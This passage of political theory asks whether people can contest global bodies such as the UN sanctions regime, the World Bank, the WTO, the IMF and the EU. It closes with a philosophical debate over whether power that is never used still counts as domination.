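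The office is also fragile. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract whose renewal depended on the UN's budget, and he once had to postpone an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the journey. He thought that many listed people did not know they could apply. He resigned in March 2025, with effect from October, and NEB reported in *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* that the Cameroonian judge Vera Ngassa succeeded him. People on other UN lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. Someone on the Yemen list, for example, has to apply to a "Focal Point", according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. In 2024 the Council decided to strengthen that office, but its work does not lead to removal by default.

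Even so, the default rule is a gain by the republican standard. The Swedes needed the United States to agree to their removal, whereas a petitioner with a favourable recommendation is removed unless all the committee's members oppose it or one of them takes the case to the Council. But the Council grants this protection for a few years at a time, most recently for three years from June 2024, and could let the office lapse.

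### People in the way of a project

In 1992 an independent review found that the World Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement when it financed the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. The Bank's board, which represents lending and borrowing governments, set up the Inspection Panel the following year. The Panel has three members who do not answer to the Bank's management. Complainants must first have raised the problem with Bank staff, and they must argue that the Bank's failure to follow its own policies has harmed them or is likely to. They cannot challenge the policies themselves.

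During the 1990s the World Bank's board rejected several of the Inspection Panel's proposals to investigate. Since a 1999 reform, the board has let investigations go ahead without first debating the merits of the complaint. In its first 25 years the Panel received about 130 complaints and investigated roughly a quarter of them. Some of the others did not qualify, and in some cases the Bank dealt with the problem early.

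Some complaints have stopped projects. The Panel's first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. In 2000 the Panel criticised the Bank's preparation of a Chinese plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in an area where Tibetans and Mongols lived. When the board asked for further work, China withdrew its request for the loan and said it would pay for the plan itself. The complaint restrained the Bank but gave the people living there no power over their own government.

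An investigator's finding may achieve little if nobody has to act on it, as a case from India shows. In 2013 the complaints office of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, found that the IFC had not properly examined how a coal-fired power station at Mundra would affect nearby fishing communities. The IFC's management rejected much of the criticism, so local people sued in the United States. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided in their favour that international organisations do not have absolute immunity from lawsuits, but lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had too little connection with the United States.

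The Panel gives complainants something close to Bohman's power to initiate deliberation, since a group of villagers can make the Bank answer them and make its board discuss what staff did to them. But they cannot make the Bank change anything. The board decides what happens next, and its votes roughly follow financial contributions.

### Trade judges and the member that blocked them

Until December 2019, the WTO had perhaps the strongest complaints system of any global body. A government that thought another had broken trade rules could bring a case before a panel of experts, and either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms. The ruling became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, voted to reject it, so a powerful country that lost could not block it. In 1997, for example, Costa Rica won a case against the United States over limits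 on imported underwear.

Enforcement still favoured large economies. A winner's last resort was to impose trade sanctions on the loser, and sanctions by a tiny economy do a large one little harm. After Antigua won a challenge to American restrictions on online gambling, arbitrators allowed it in 2007 to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. Brazil, which won a dispute over American cotton subsidies, could threaten more damage. It obtained annual payments from the United States and then a final settlement of $300 million in 2014.

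The WTO's members appoint its appeal judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States began to do this systematically in 2017, and on 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, although an appeal needs three. American governments of both parties complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated their own rulings as precedents and created obligations members had never accepted. The last complaint has some force, for the reasons Bellamy and Waldron give against constitutional courts. But blocking appointments let one member take the right of appeal away from all the others. Some 130 governments have repeatedly proposed to fill the vacancies, and the United States has refused every time.

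A government that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. Indonesia did this after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it after panels ruled against its steel tariffs. Governments started nearly 40 disputes in 2018 but no more than about ten in any year from 2020 to 2024. The pandemic may explain part of the fall.

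In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them and to be bound by the result. By mid-2025 it covered more than 50 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU's states separately and including Japan and the United Kingdom. The arbitrators had decided only two appeals under it, between the EU and Colombia in 2022 and between the EU and China in 2025. The arrangement shows that states can preserve a right of appeal without the strongest country, but it doesn't help a government with a complaint against the United States, which has not joined.

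### Votes and loans at the IMF

Votes in the IMF depend mainly on members' quotas, the sums they pay in, which roughly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, Japan and China just over 6 per cent each, and Argentina, the Fund's largest borrower, less than 0.7 per cent. Changing the quotas or the IMF's founding treaty requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block such a change alone. In 2010 the members agreed on a reform that gave emerging economies a larger share, but it took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which would leave the distribution of votes unchanged.

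The United States has no legal veto over IMF lending, because a loan needs only a simple majority on the executive board, which usually decides without a formal vote. But the governments with the most votes seldom need to borrow, while those subject to the Fund's conditions have few votes. Lenders can reasonably say that nobody would contribute to a fund controlled by its debtors, which would justify giving borrowers a small share of the votes but does not explain why they cannot appeal to an independent tribunal.

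The IMF has an Independent Evaluation Office, which studies its policies in general but does not rule on complaints, and a tribunal that hears only employment disputes. Loan conditions are also hard to challenge because the borrowing government sets out the programme in a letter of intent, which formally makes the conditions its own policies. Citizens can therefore contest them only at home. In 2013 Portugal's Constitutional Court struck down four budget measures that the government had adopted during its rescue by the EU and the IMF. The government still had to meet the lenders' deficit target, so it looked for savings elsewhere.

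Public pressure can work when the main shareholders accept it. The IMF charges more for very large or long-standing loans, and borrowers and campaigners argued for years that these surcharges punished countries in distress. In October 2024 the board reduced the cost of borrowing, saving debtors about $1.2 billion a year by the Fund's estimate. The borrowers' arguments may well have been good, but a change of this kind needs 70 per cent of the votes, and the decision still belonged to the lenders.

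### Who has left

Governments without an effective way to complain can in principle withdraw. The strongest recent example is the United States, which gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO) and left a year later. It had been the largest contributor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States has its own disease laboratories and can buy the vaccines it needs, but countries that rely on the WHO for both now get less help. The United States has also begun to negotiate health aid with African governments one by one, starting with Kenya in December 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 other international organisations, including the UN's climate convention.

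Poor countries leave global and regional bodies too. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African regional bloc in January 2025 and announced that September that they would also leave the criminal court. But all five have remained members of the IMF. Indonesia, the last country to leave the IMF, did so in 1965 and rejoined within two years. Hugo Chávez announced in 2007 that Venezuela would leave, but it never did.

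Pettit's doubts about exit concern its effect on a country, but these cases suggest that its effect on the country's rulers matters at least as much. A government that leaves the IMF loses access to its loans, but it may gain by leaving a court that could try its officials. The victims whom the court might have helped lose out, and the government does not have to consult them. One way to limit this harm is for the court to keep jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. The International Criminal Court did this with the Philippines, and in March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on its warrant.

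### Administrative law beyond the state

These procedures arose separately, each in response to its own scandal or dispute. The legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that such procedures belong to a single developing field. Within a state, administrative law makes officials consult the people concerned, give reasons, keep to their legal powers and accept review of their decisions. The three scholars observed that much global regulation is also administration, carried out by officials of international organisations, networks of national regulators such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and even private bodies that set technical standards. They thought similar duties could apply to all of these.

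India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO when the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles to its satisfaction. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but objected that American officials decided which countries qualified without giving them a hearing or written reasons. The United States changed its procedure and kept the ban, and the Appellate Body upheld the new version in 2001. Asian exporters thus gained a way to argue with American officials they could not vote out.

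Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart set aside the question of whether global bodies could be democratic, since nobody agrees on who the global public is. Their proposal is close to Pettit's editorial control and has the same limits. The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni warned that better procedures could make unjust institutions look acceptable without changing whom they serve, and the British administrative law scholar Carol Harlow doubted that the proposal's principles were as universal as they seemed. The shrimp case partly supports Chimni's warning, because the exporters gained a hearing but the United States still decided how other countries should fish if they wanted to sell to it.

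Procedures also differ in whether anyone outside the institution can enforce them. Kadi could turn to judges whom the Security Council could neither appoint nor dismiss, while WTO members depended on a tribunal that the United States could leave without judges by blocking appointments. Krisch has since argued for a pluralist order in which no court or council has the final say over the others, so that each has to take the others' objections seriously. Kadi's success supports this view. But such an order also gives strong states room to ignore rulings, and it helps only people who can reach a court that other institutions have reason to respect.

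The IMF could adopt a modest version of these ideas without first redistributing votes. Under guidelines in force since 2002, its staff are supposed to limit conditions to what a programme needs to succeed. An inspection panel could hear complaints from governments, unions or pensioners that a condition exceeded this limit. The board would still write the guidelines, but the panel's findings could take effect unless a large majority of the board voted to reject them.

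## The European Union as a test

Most people who complain to a global body ultimately depend on governments that need not listen to them. The European Union is a better test of whether people can control an authority above the state, because it has nearly every institution that republicans recommend. Its laws bind 27 states and about 450 million people, who elect a parliament and can go to independent courts. Each government can veto changes to the treaties, and any state may leave. But conditions in the Union are unusually favourable, since its members are fairly wealthy neighbours that have to be democracies to join. Any domination that persists there is likely to be worse in bodies with fewer safeguards, while arrangements that work there may fail elsewhere.

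The European Commission, which has one member from each state, has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. Most proposals need the approval of both the Council, where national ministers vote, and the European Parliament, which has 720 elected members. A proposal normally passes the Council if 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population, support it. National officials then put the law into effect. If a government fails to do so, the Commission can sue it before the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Individuals can challenge EU acts through national courts, but the *Plaumann* test keeps most of them from suing directly in the EU courts. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, sets the general direction, usually by consensus.

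### The democratic deficit

Critics have long complained that the Union has a democratic deficit. In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Follesdal and Hix sorted the usual complaints into five. The first four are that national ministers make decisions in Brussels that their own parliaments cannot control, that the European Parliament is too weak to make up for this, that elections to it depend on national politics, and that the institutions are remote and hard to understand. The fifth is that governments can therefore agree in Brussels on policies that their voters would not have let them adopt at home.

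The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thinks these critics apply the wrong standard. He compares the Union to a regulatory agency that corrects market failures in ways that leave nobody worse off. He argues that an elected majority would use this work for its own short-term advantage. He wants more openness, better expertise, and review by courts and ombudsmen. These measures resemble Pettit's means of contestation, but Majone wants them to make the Union's decisions credible, not to give people control over it.

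Andrew Moravcsik, another political scientist, bases his defence of the Union on the number of bodies that must agree before it acts. National governments answer to their voters, the European Parliament has gained power, and courts review the result, so he expects only compromises near the political centre to survive. He also thinks that voters care little about most of what the Union does, and that officials insulated from elections sometimes serve widely shared but unorganised interests better than elected politicians, whom lobbies can capture.

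Both arguments fit the distinction, popularized by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Scharpf thought the Union could claim output legitimacy only within limits. Its judges can strike down national rules that obstruct trade, but governments often cannot agree on common rules to replace them, so market freedoms tend to advance faster than social protection.

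Follesdal and Hix accept that insulation suits courts and food safety agencies, but they deny that most EU policy leaves nobody worse off. Opening a market hurts firms that sold only at home, and farm subsidies cost taxpayers money. They grant Moravcsik that the Union's policies may be fairly close to what the average European voter wants, but object that nothing ensures this will continue. The subjects of a benevolent ruler have no reliable way to keep him benevolent or to choose a benevolent successor. Voters also form their preferences partly by hearing rival parties argue, so nobody can tell what Europeans would want after a debate that has not taken place. And without an opposition that offers a different European government, people who dislike a policy have little choice but to oppose the Union itself.

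Republicans should accept the point about benevolent rulers, since they make the same argument against the kind master. But elections since 2006 have provided only part of the contest that Follesdal and Hix want. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, made joint approval by Parliament and Council the normal procedure for passing laws. In 2014 the party groups named candidates for Commission president, and the winning group's candidate got the job. In 2019 governments passed over the candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not campaigned. She led her party's campaign in 2024, but about half of eligible voters did not vote. Parliament can dismiss a Commission by a two-thirds majority, and a motion to dismiss hers failed in July 2025 by 360 votes to 175. Voters still have no direct way to replace a Commission with a rival one.

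### One people or many

Follesdal and Hix want a contest for leadership of the whole Union, but Bellamy thinks the Union lacks a people that could control such leaders. In *'An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe'*, Bellamy (2013) cites findings that fewer than 15 per cent of EU citizens consistently saw themselves as Europeans, while about 40 per cent had an exclusively national identity. Most parties, newspapers and campaigns were also national. The findings are from 2008 and may be out of date, but his argument depends less on feelings of identity than on whether citizens follow the same debates and have a similar stake in the results.

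Bellamy proposes a "republican intergovernmentalism", which he later developed in *A Republican Europe of States* (2019). On this view the Union is legitimate as an association of democratic peoples if its members uphold representative democracy, their governments share control of the Union equally, citizens of one state suffer no discrimination in another, and membership is voluntary. Bellamy finds these conditions in the treaties, although practice often falls short of them. In his view even the European Parliament represents separate peoples, because seats are allocated to states and small states get more than their share by population. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six, so a German member represents about nine times as many people as a Maltese one.

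Bellamy (2017), in *A European republic of sovereign states*, argues that popular control needs state sovereignty, and that moving sovereignty to a larger state or scattering it among many bodies would probably increase domination. His condition of equal control is harder to meet than it appears. For example, he wants the member states to have ultimate control over the Court of Justice, and criticises it for rulings that weakened national trade unions and welfare systems. But governments can overturn the Court's reading of a treaty only by unanimous amendment, so Bellamy's objection to domestic constitutional courts also applies to a central institution of his association.

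Writers on demoicracy such as Kalypso Nicolaïdis, whose idea Ronzoni extends beyond Europe, also reject the idea of a single European people. In *The Case for Demoicracy in the European Union* (2013), Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig argue that a demoicracy must treat both individuals and whole peoples as members, so a law should need a majority of citizens' representatives as well as a majority of states. This justifies the present pairing of Parliament and Council better than Bellamy's account does, but it leaves open what should happen when two peoples vote democratically for incompatible things.

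Bohman sees the Union as a possible transnational democracy, in which many overlapping publics share power. He hopes that parties and interest groups will divide people along lines that cut across national borders. Bellamy replies that European parties and associations are mostly umbrellas for national ones. The Union does have an institution close to Bohman's democratic minimum. Since 2012 a million citizens from at least seven states have been able to ask the Commission to propose a law. In 2021, after 1.4 million people had called for an end to caged farming, the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the organisers took it to court. The signatures put the subject on the agenda, but the Commission still decided what to propose and when.

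### Parliaments with a yellow card

Bellamy hopes that national parliaments can keep the Union within its proper limits. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the Union should act only where states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. According to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*, each national parliament has two votes and eight weeks to object that a proposal breaks this principle. If objections reach one third of the votes, or one quarter for proposals on justice and policing, the Commission must review the proposal, but it may still keep, change or withdraw the text. This procedure is called the "yellow card". An "orange card", which needs a majority of the votes, lets the Council or the European Parliament stop the proposal early. Parliaments have triggered the yellow card three times but have never triggered the orange card.

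| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Monti II, on the right to strike across borders | 19 of 54 | 18 | Denied any breach but withdrew the proposal |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept the proposal |
| 2016 | Pay for workers sent temporarily to another state | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept the proposal |

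Monti II, a draft law from the Commission, followed two Court of Justice rulings in 2007. In one case, a Finnish ferry company wanted to register a ship in Estonia and pay its crew less, and a union threatened to strike. In the other, Swedish unions blockaded a building site where a Latvian firm would not accept their pay agreement. The Court held that such action restricts the freedom to do business across borders, so unions have to justify it. The draft tried to reconcile the right to strike with that freedom. The Commission withdrew it, saying it was unlikely to get enough support from governments and the European Parliament.

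The national parliaments may have helped to stop the draft, but the rulings that had caused the dispute stayed in force. *The Early Warning System and the Monti II Regulation* (Goldoni 2014) defends a political reading of the procedure, in which parliaments guard what is essential in their own constitutions. That reading describes their actions well, but yellow cards cannot overturn a judgment or propose a better law.

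In the dispute over workers' pay, ten of the eleven objecting countries were in central and eastern Europe, where firms competed through lower wages. The law passed in 2018 after long bargaining. Only Hungary and Poland voted against it, and they sued and lost. Many of the countries whose parliaments had objected therefore did not vote against the final law. Moravcsik's reading fits this case best, since the concessions came from bargaining among ministers in the Council. The parliaments' only control over the Commission was to make it explain itself.

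National parliaments now use the procedure rarely. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records 252 opinions from national parliaments, of which only 14 alleged a breach of subsidiarity. In its resolution *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), passed by 337 votes to 245, the European Parliament noted little evidence that objections significantly changed proposals. It called for giving national parliaments twelve weeks to object instead of eight, and a "green card" that would give them a more active role. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) that formal changes would require a treaty amendment. It does give a joint reply once objections reach seven votes, which gives parliaments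 a better explanation but no more power.

### Greek voters and their creditors

From 2010 Greece could not borrow on terms it could afford, so it relied on loans from other euro states and the IMF, which demanded spending cuts in return. In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government under Alexis Tsipras that promised to end the cuts. The creditors held to their conditions, and at the end of June Tsipras called a referendum on them. The next day the European Central Bank (ECB), which issues the euro, refused to raise its limit on emergency credit to Greek banks. The government closed the banks and let people withdraw only €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms.

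Eight days later, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted terms that were in some ways harsher. Greece would get up to €86 billion over three years in return for pension cuts, higher sales taxes and a fund to manage and sell public assets worth €50 billion. His government also agreed to clear draft laws in the relevant areas with the creditors before taking them to the public or to parliament. During the negotiations the German finance ministry had suggested that Greece might otherwise leave the euro for at least five years.

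Greek voters controlled their government about as well as voters anywhere do, but their government had to ask the creditors for permission. Pettit describes a small country as being in this position when a foreign bank holds its debt. Defenders of the creditors can answer that the creditors' own voters also had a claim, since the German parliament approved talks on the new loan by 439 votes to 119, and that refusing to lend is not in itself domination. But Greece was not an ordinary borrower, because it had given up its currency to a central bank that it could not instruct, and leaving the euro would probably have ruined its banks. The creditors' power came partly from an institution that both sides had joined as equals.

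Bellamy had written two years earlier that the Union's new budget rules "institutionalise a system of domination of the creditor over the debtor states". The events of 2015 support his claim. He also observed that governments had designed the rescues largely outside the Union's normal procedures. The rescue fund had its own treaty and allocated votes by capital, so Germany, with about 27 per cent, could block a loan. Finance ministers set the terms in the Eurogroup, an informal meeting that people cannot sue for damages, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2020. The many checks that Moravcsik describes hardly applied. Majone's account hardly applied either, because the decisions were about which countries' taxpayers, pensioners and bank customers would bear the losses. Scharpf concluded that the crisis had damaged output legitimacy as well. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment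 rose above 27 per cent.

A European election might have let voters in every state choose between ways of sharing these losses, as Follesdal and Hix would wish. But Greeks made up only about 2 per cent of the Union's population, so they could have won only with allies among taxpayers elsewhere. Without such allies, they would have been a sticky minority. The crisis therefore supports Bellamy's diagnosis more than any remedy. He suggested that generous temporary transfers might be justified to keep all the peoples able to govern themselves.

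In 2020, during the pandemic, EU governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together and to distribute more than half of it as grants, and every national parliament ratified the necessary decision. Greece left its last rescue programme in 2018, and in December 2025 the euro states' finance ministers elected the Greek minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, to chair them. Relations among the governments have become more equal. But votes in the euro states' rescue fund are still weighted by the capital each state contributes, so a state that needed a new loan would again face lenders more powerful than itself.

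### The central bank and the German judges

Like the Federal Reserve, the ECB has a known goal, price stability, and its president answers questions in the European Parliament. But the treaties forbid it to take instructions, and governments can normally change its mandate only by unanimous amendment, whereas the US Congress can change the Federal Reserve's by passing a law. In August 2011, as the ECB prepared to buy Italian bonds, its president and his designated successor secretly wrote to the Italian government to ask for spending cuts and looser rules on dismissing workers, though Italian voters had never given the bank any say over employment law. A newspaper published the letter the following month.

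From 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to raise inflation. About 1,750 Germans complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that the bank was exceeding its powers. The Court of Justice upheld the purchases in 2018, but in May 2020 the German judges refused to accept its ruling. They held that neither the bank nor the Court of Justice had properly weighed the programme's economic side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. Unless the bank showed within three months that it had done so, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The ECB handed over documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The German court rejected a further challenge in 2021.

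Ordinary citizens obtained reasons from a body they could not vote out, much as Kadi did from the EU's institutions. Majone could welcome the result, because the ECB explained its policy better and kept it. The result also supports the demoicratic idea that each people keeps some power to call common institutions to account. But the German judges' threat carried weight because Germany's central bank holds about a quarter of the ECB's capital. Maltese judges could have issued the same judgment with little effect. Portuguese borrowers who benefited from the purchases had no part in the German case, although it could have raised their interest rates.

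National courts can also challenge the Union on behalf of governments that want to escape control. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that central parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. The ruling party had appointed some of the tribunal's judges in disputed circumstances, and the decision helped the government resist EU judgments on its treatment of judges. A union that lets national courts object needs some way to tell independent courts from captured ones. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the Polish tribunal was not independent.

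### Money and the rule of law

The Union can in principle suspend a member's votes if its government seriously breaches democratic values, but all the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other. In 2020 the Union therefore adopted a regulation that lets the Council, by qualified majority, withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. Both countries challenged it, and the Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022. That December the Council suspended €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary over its weak protection against corruption. The Commission held back more from both countries under other rules, mainly because of concerns about their courts.

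Other EU governments controlled Hungary's government through money that its people needed. The regulation requires the government to keep paying the intended recipients from its own budget, which formally protects them. But the Council also barred new EU grants to Hungarian universities run by trusts with ties to the ruling party, so students and researchers lost access to funding over decisions they had not made. Gädeke's argument that a people keeps its claims when its state fails it applies to these students and researchers.

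Bellamy's association can still justify some pressure on Hungary, because the association's legitimacy depends on each minister in the Council representing a people. The European Parliament declared in 2022 that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. If that was right, a minister whom voters could not easily remove was helping to make laws for everyone else in the Union, and the other peoples had a complaint of their own, apart from any concern for Hungarians.

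It matters who judges whether the conditions on EU funds are met, and the Commission's conduct has given grounds for suspicion. On 13 December 2023 it released about €10 billion to Hungary, citing court reforms. The next day EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to veto the talks but left the room while the others decided. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release, and in February 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended annulling it. Whether or not there was a bargain, the veto gave one government power over the other 26 and over Ukraine.

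Poland began to receive the money after voters removed the governing party in October 2023. The Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in February 2024, although the new government had presented only a plan for the courts and the president could still block the laws needed to carry it out. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Orbán after a campaign in which his opponent, Péter Magyar, promised to bring the blocked funds home. It is hard to tell how much the money influenced either election. But both results support Follesdal and Hix on one point, because an opposition ready to govern gave voters a means of correction that no EU procedure had supplied.

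### Britain's exit

In June 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the Union, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. The other members could not prevent this, which supports Bellamy's claim that the Union is a voluntary association. Greece had the same legal right to leave the Union, but the treaties have no procedure for leaving the euro while remaining a member, and Greece's creditors used the prospect of exit against it. Britain had its own currency and one of the world's largest economies. In February 2016 its government had used the coming vote to win a promise that it could limit welfare payments to new arrivals from other member states. This difference supports Pettit's doubt that a right to leave protects the states that most need protection.

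Leaving was expensive even for Britain. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, assumes that leaving will make the country's productivity about 4 per cent lower in the long run than if it had stayed. Voters may reasonably accept such a cost to govern themselves. But many who voted to leave wanted a different migration policy, and they had no European government to vote out. Follesdal and Hix predicted this confusion between opposing a policy and opposing the whole system. Their explanation is incomplete, because Britain's own government decided in 2004 to admit workers from the new member states at once, when most other governments made them wait.

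Leaving the EU gave British voters control over many laws, but unevenly. Northern Ireland, where 56 per cent of voters had wanted to stay, no longer elects members of the European Parliament but still follows many EU rules on goods, to avoid a hard border on the island of Ireland. Under a 2023 agreement, 30 of the 90 members of its Assembly can ask the British government to block a new or amended rule. Unionist members first tried this in December 2024, over chemical labels, and the government refused the following month. The Assembly also voted by 48 to 36 to keep the arrangements for four more years, so its members had some authorial control over the arrangements as a whole, as well as a weak editorial power over individual rules.

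The rest of Britain may also accept some rules that it does not make. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to work towards a deal under which Britain would follow EU food safety law as it changes, in exchange for fewer border checks. British officials could comment on new rules while the Commission drafts them, but no British minister or elected representative would vote on them. Parliament in London could end the deal, as it ended membership, so the rules would not bind Britain permanently against its will. But exporters would soon rely on the lighter checks, so ending the deal, Britain's only remaining means of control, would become more disruptive each year.

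## Whether power that is never abused still dominates

Republicans hold that a power to interfere makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. Britain might follow EU food law for thirty years and find that every new rule happens to suit its exporters. Most people would call that arrangement a success, but republicans would still see a loss of freedom if Britain could no longer afford to leave. Much of the case for making global bodies contestable rests on this view of freedom. If it is false, contestation may still be a useful safeguard, but people under a body that reliably decides well would lose little by being unable to challenge it.

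### Clara and Daniel

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference probable. Shnayderman (2012) explains in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* that they mean the probability at the time, whatever happens later. On this view, a slave who was never beaten was still less free than his neighbours if a beating had been likely all along.

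Suppose Clara has no master, but robbers turn her back on 5 per cent of her trips to market. Daniel has a kind master, who would stop him on 0.1 per cent of his. In both cases, the chance of interference is the chance that somebody wants to interfere multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. One way to fill in the figures is this:

| | Clara (no master) | Daniel (kind master) |
|---|---|---|
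| Chance that somebody wants to interfere | 25% | 0.1% |
| Chance that he succeeds if he wants to | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of interference | 5% | 0.1% |

Carter and Kramer judge freedom by how likely interference is. Clara is fifty times as likely as Daniel to lose her trip to market, so on their view Daniel is freer to go. Pettit judges it by how likely interference would be to succeed if somebody wanted to interfere. Companions and constables stop four robbers out of five, but nothing stops Daniel's master, so Daniel can go only with his master's permission. On Pettit's view, Clara is therefore freer.

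Republicans therefore do not ignore probability. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) write that protecting a person always means making it more probable that others will not interfere, however inclined they are to do so. They would not call Clara perfectly free either, since one robber in five gets through, and a robber who catches her alone has her in his power for that moment. The disagreement is about whether a weak wish to interfere can make up for a lack of protection. If a preacher persuades every master to be gentler, Carter and Kramer will say the slaves have become freer, while Pettit will say they are more comfortable but no freer.

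The figure of 0.1 per cent also makes Daniel seem better off than he would be on Carter and Kramer's view, because it covers only something his master hardly minds. Suppose that Daniel could do ten things this week. His master would stop nine of them 0.1 per cent of the time, and the tenth, attending a meeting against slavery, 60 per cent of the time. Daniel's average risk of being stopped is then about 6.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Clara. If there is also a 3 per cent chance each year that his master will die or sell him, he has a 46 per cent chance of passing to someone else within twenty years.

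Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, conclude that a slave could be almost as free as other people only if his master were extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave did, to sell him or give him away, or to die without arranging for his release. They call this case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", and for human slavery they are right.

Their view and Pettit's will therefore usually condemn the same things. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether this is because domination and probable interference are the same thing or because they are different things that tend to occur together. If they only tend to occur together, the two views would differ about a ruler who had enormous power and almost no chance of misusing it.

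### Why Pettit will not settle for low odds

In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit objects that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Republicans make the same objection when a slave learns to manage his master. Carter and Kramer have a good answer, because they count the combinations of actions open to a person as well as the single actions. Daniel can flatter his master and go to market, but he cannot refuse to flatter him and still count on going. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to a railway network, where each choice of track opens some lines and closes others. Flattery keeps Daniel's main options open, but his need for it shows how many others are closed to him.

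This answer applies to every master except one who would be kind whatever Daniel did. Pettit thinks Daniel is unfree even then, because he still acts only with his master's permission. That would be true even if the master sincerely believed that interfering was wrong, since people sometimes do what they believe is wrong, out of weakness or malice. Freedom therefore has to hold even if the powerful party's will changes, so that nobody has to please a master or hope that he keeps his principles.

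Pettit's view explains a complaint that Carter and Kramer cannot explain as a loss of freedom. Even if Daniel somehow knew that his master would never stop him from doing anything, he could still reasonably object to being a slave. But Pettit must also decide how remote a possibility of interference can be and still count as domination.

Gerald Gaus raised this problem in 2003 by imagining an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. In the example, Gaus has never heard of the general, who never fires a missile. But the general could have interfered with Gaus's choices and nobody controlled him, so Pettit seems committed to saying that Gaus became freer when the general gave up his missiles. Gaus granted that he would have been a little less secure than he thought, but found it absurd to say he would have been less free.

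Pettit's distinction between powers that exist and powers that may one day exist doesn't help here, because the general already has his missiles. Lovett and Christopher McCammon argue that domination exists only where people take one another's actions into account, so the general would not count as dominating anyone. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this because a person can dominate others by manipulating their options without their knowledge. It accepts that the general dominates everyone within range, and takes this to show that the institutions meant to control such weapons are defective. It still excludes from domination natural accidents, threats that do not affect people's standing as citizens, and threats that could arise only if human psychology or political culture changed beyond recognition.

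This conclusion is less absurd than it sounds. The general can put an end to everything Gaus might do, but unless he makes threats, he cannot direct any of it the way a master directs a slave's day. Since domination comes in degrees, a republican can say that Gaus was a little less free and that somebody should have taken the missiles away.

Carter and Shnayderman criticise Christian List and Laura Valentini's view that people are unfree if interference is possible in situations close to the actual one, whether or not the power behind it is arbitrary. Their example is Mark, an ordinary married man whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife whenever he falls asleep. On List and Valentini's view, Mark is as unfree as a slave. He is even as unfree as a man whose wife is about to stab him, because the possibility of being stabbed has already taken away all the freedom he could lose.

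Pettit avoids this result because Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity. But he cannot rule out the possibility that some group will seize the state and then do as it likes to everyone. Kramer points out that institutions can make such a takeover less probable but not impossible, so Pettit has to say how improbable it must be. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to be sure.

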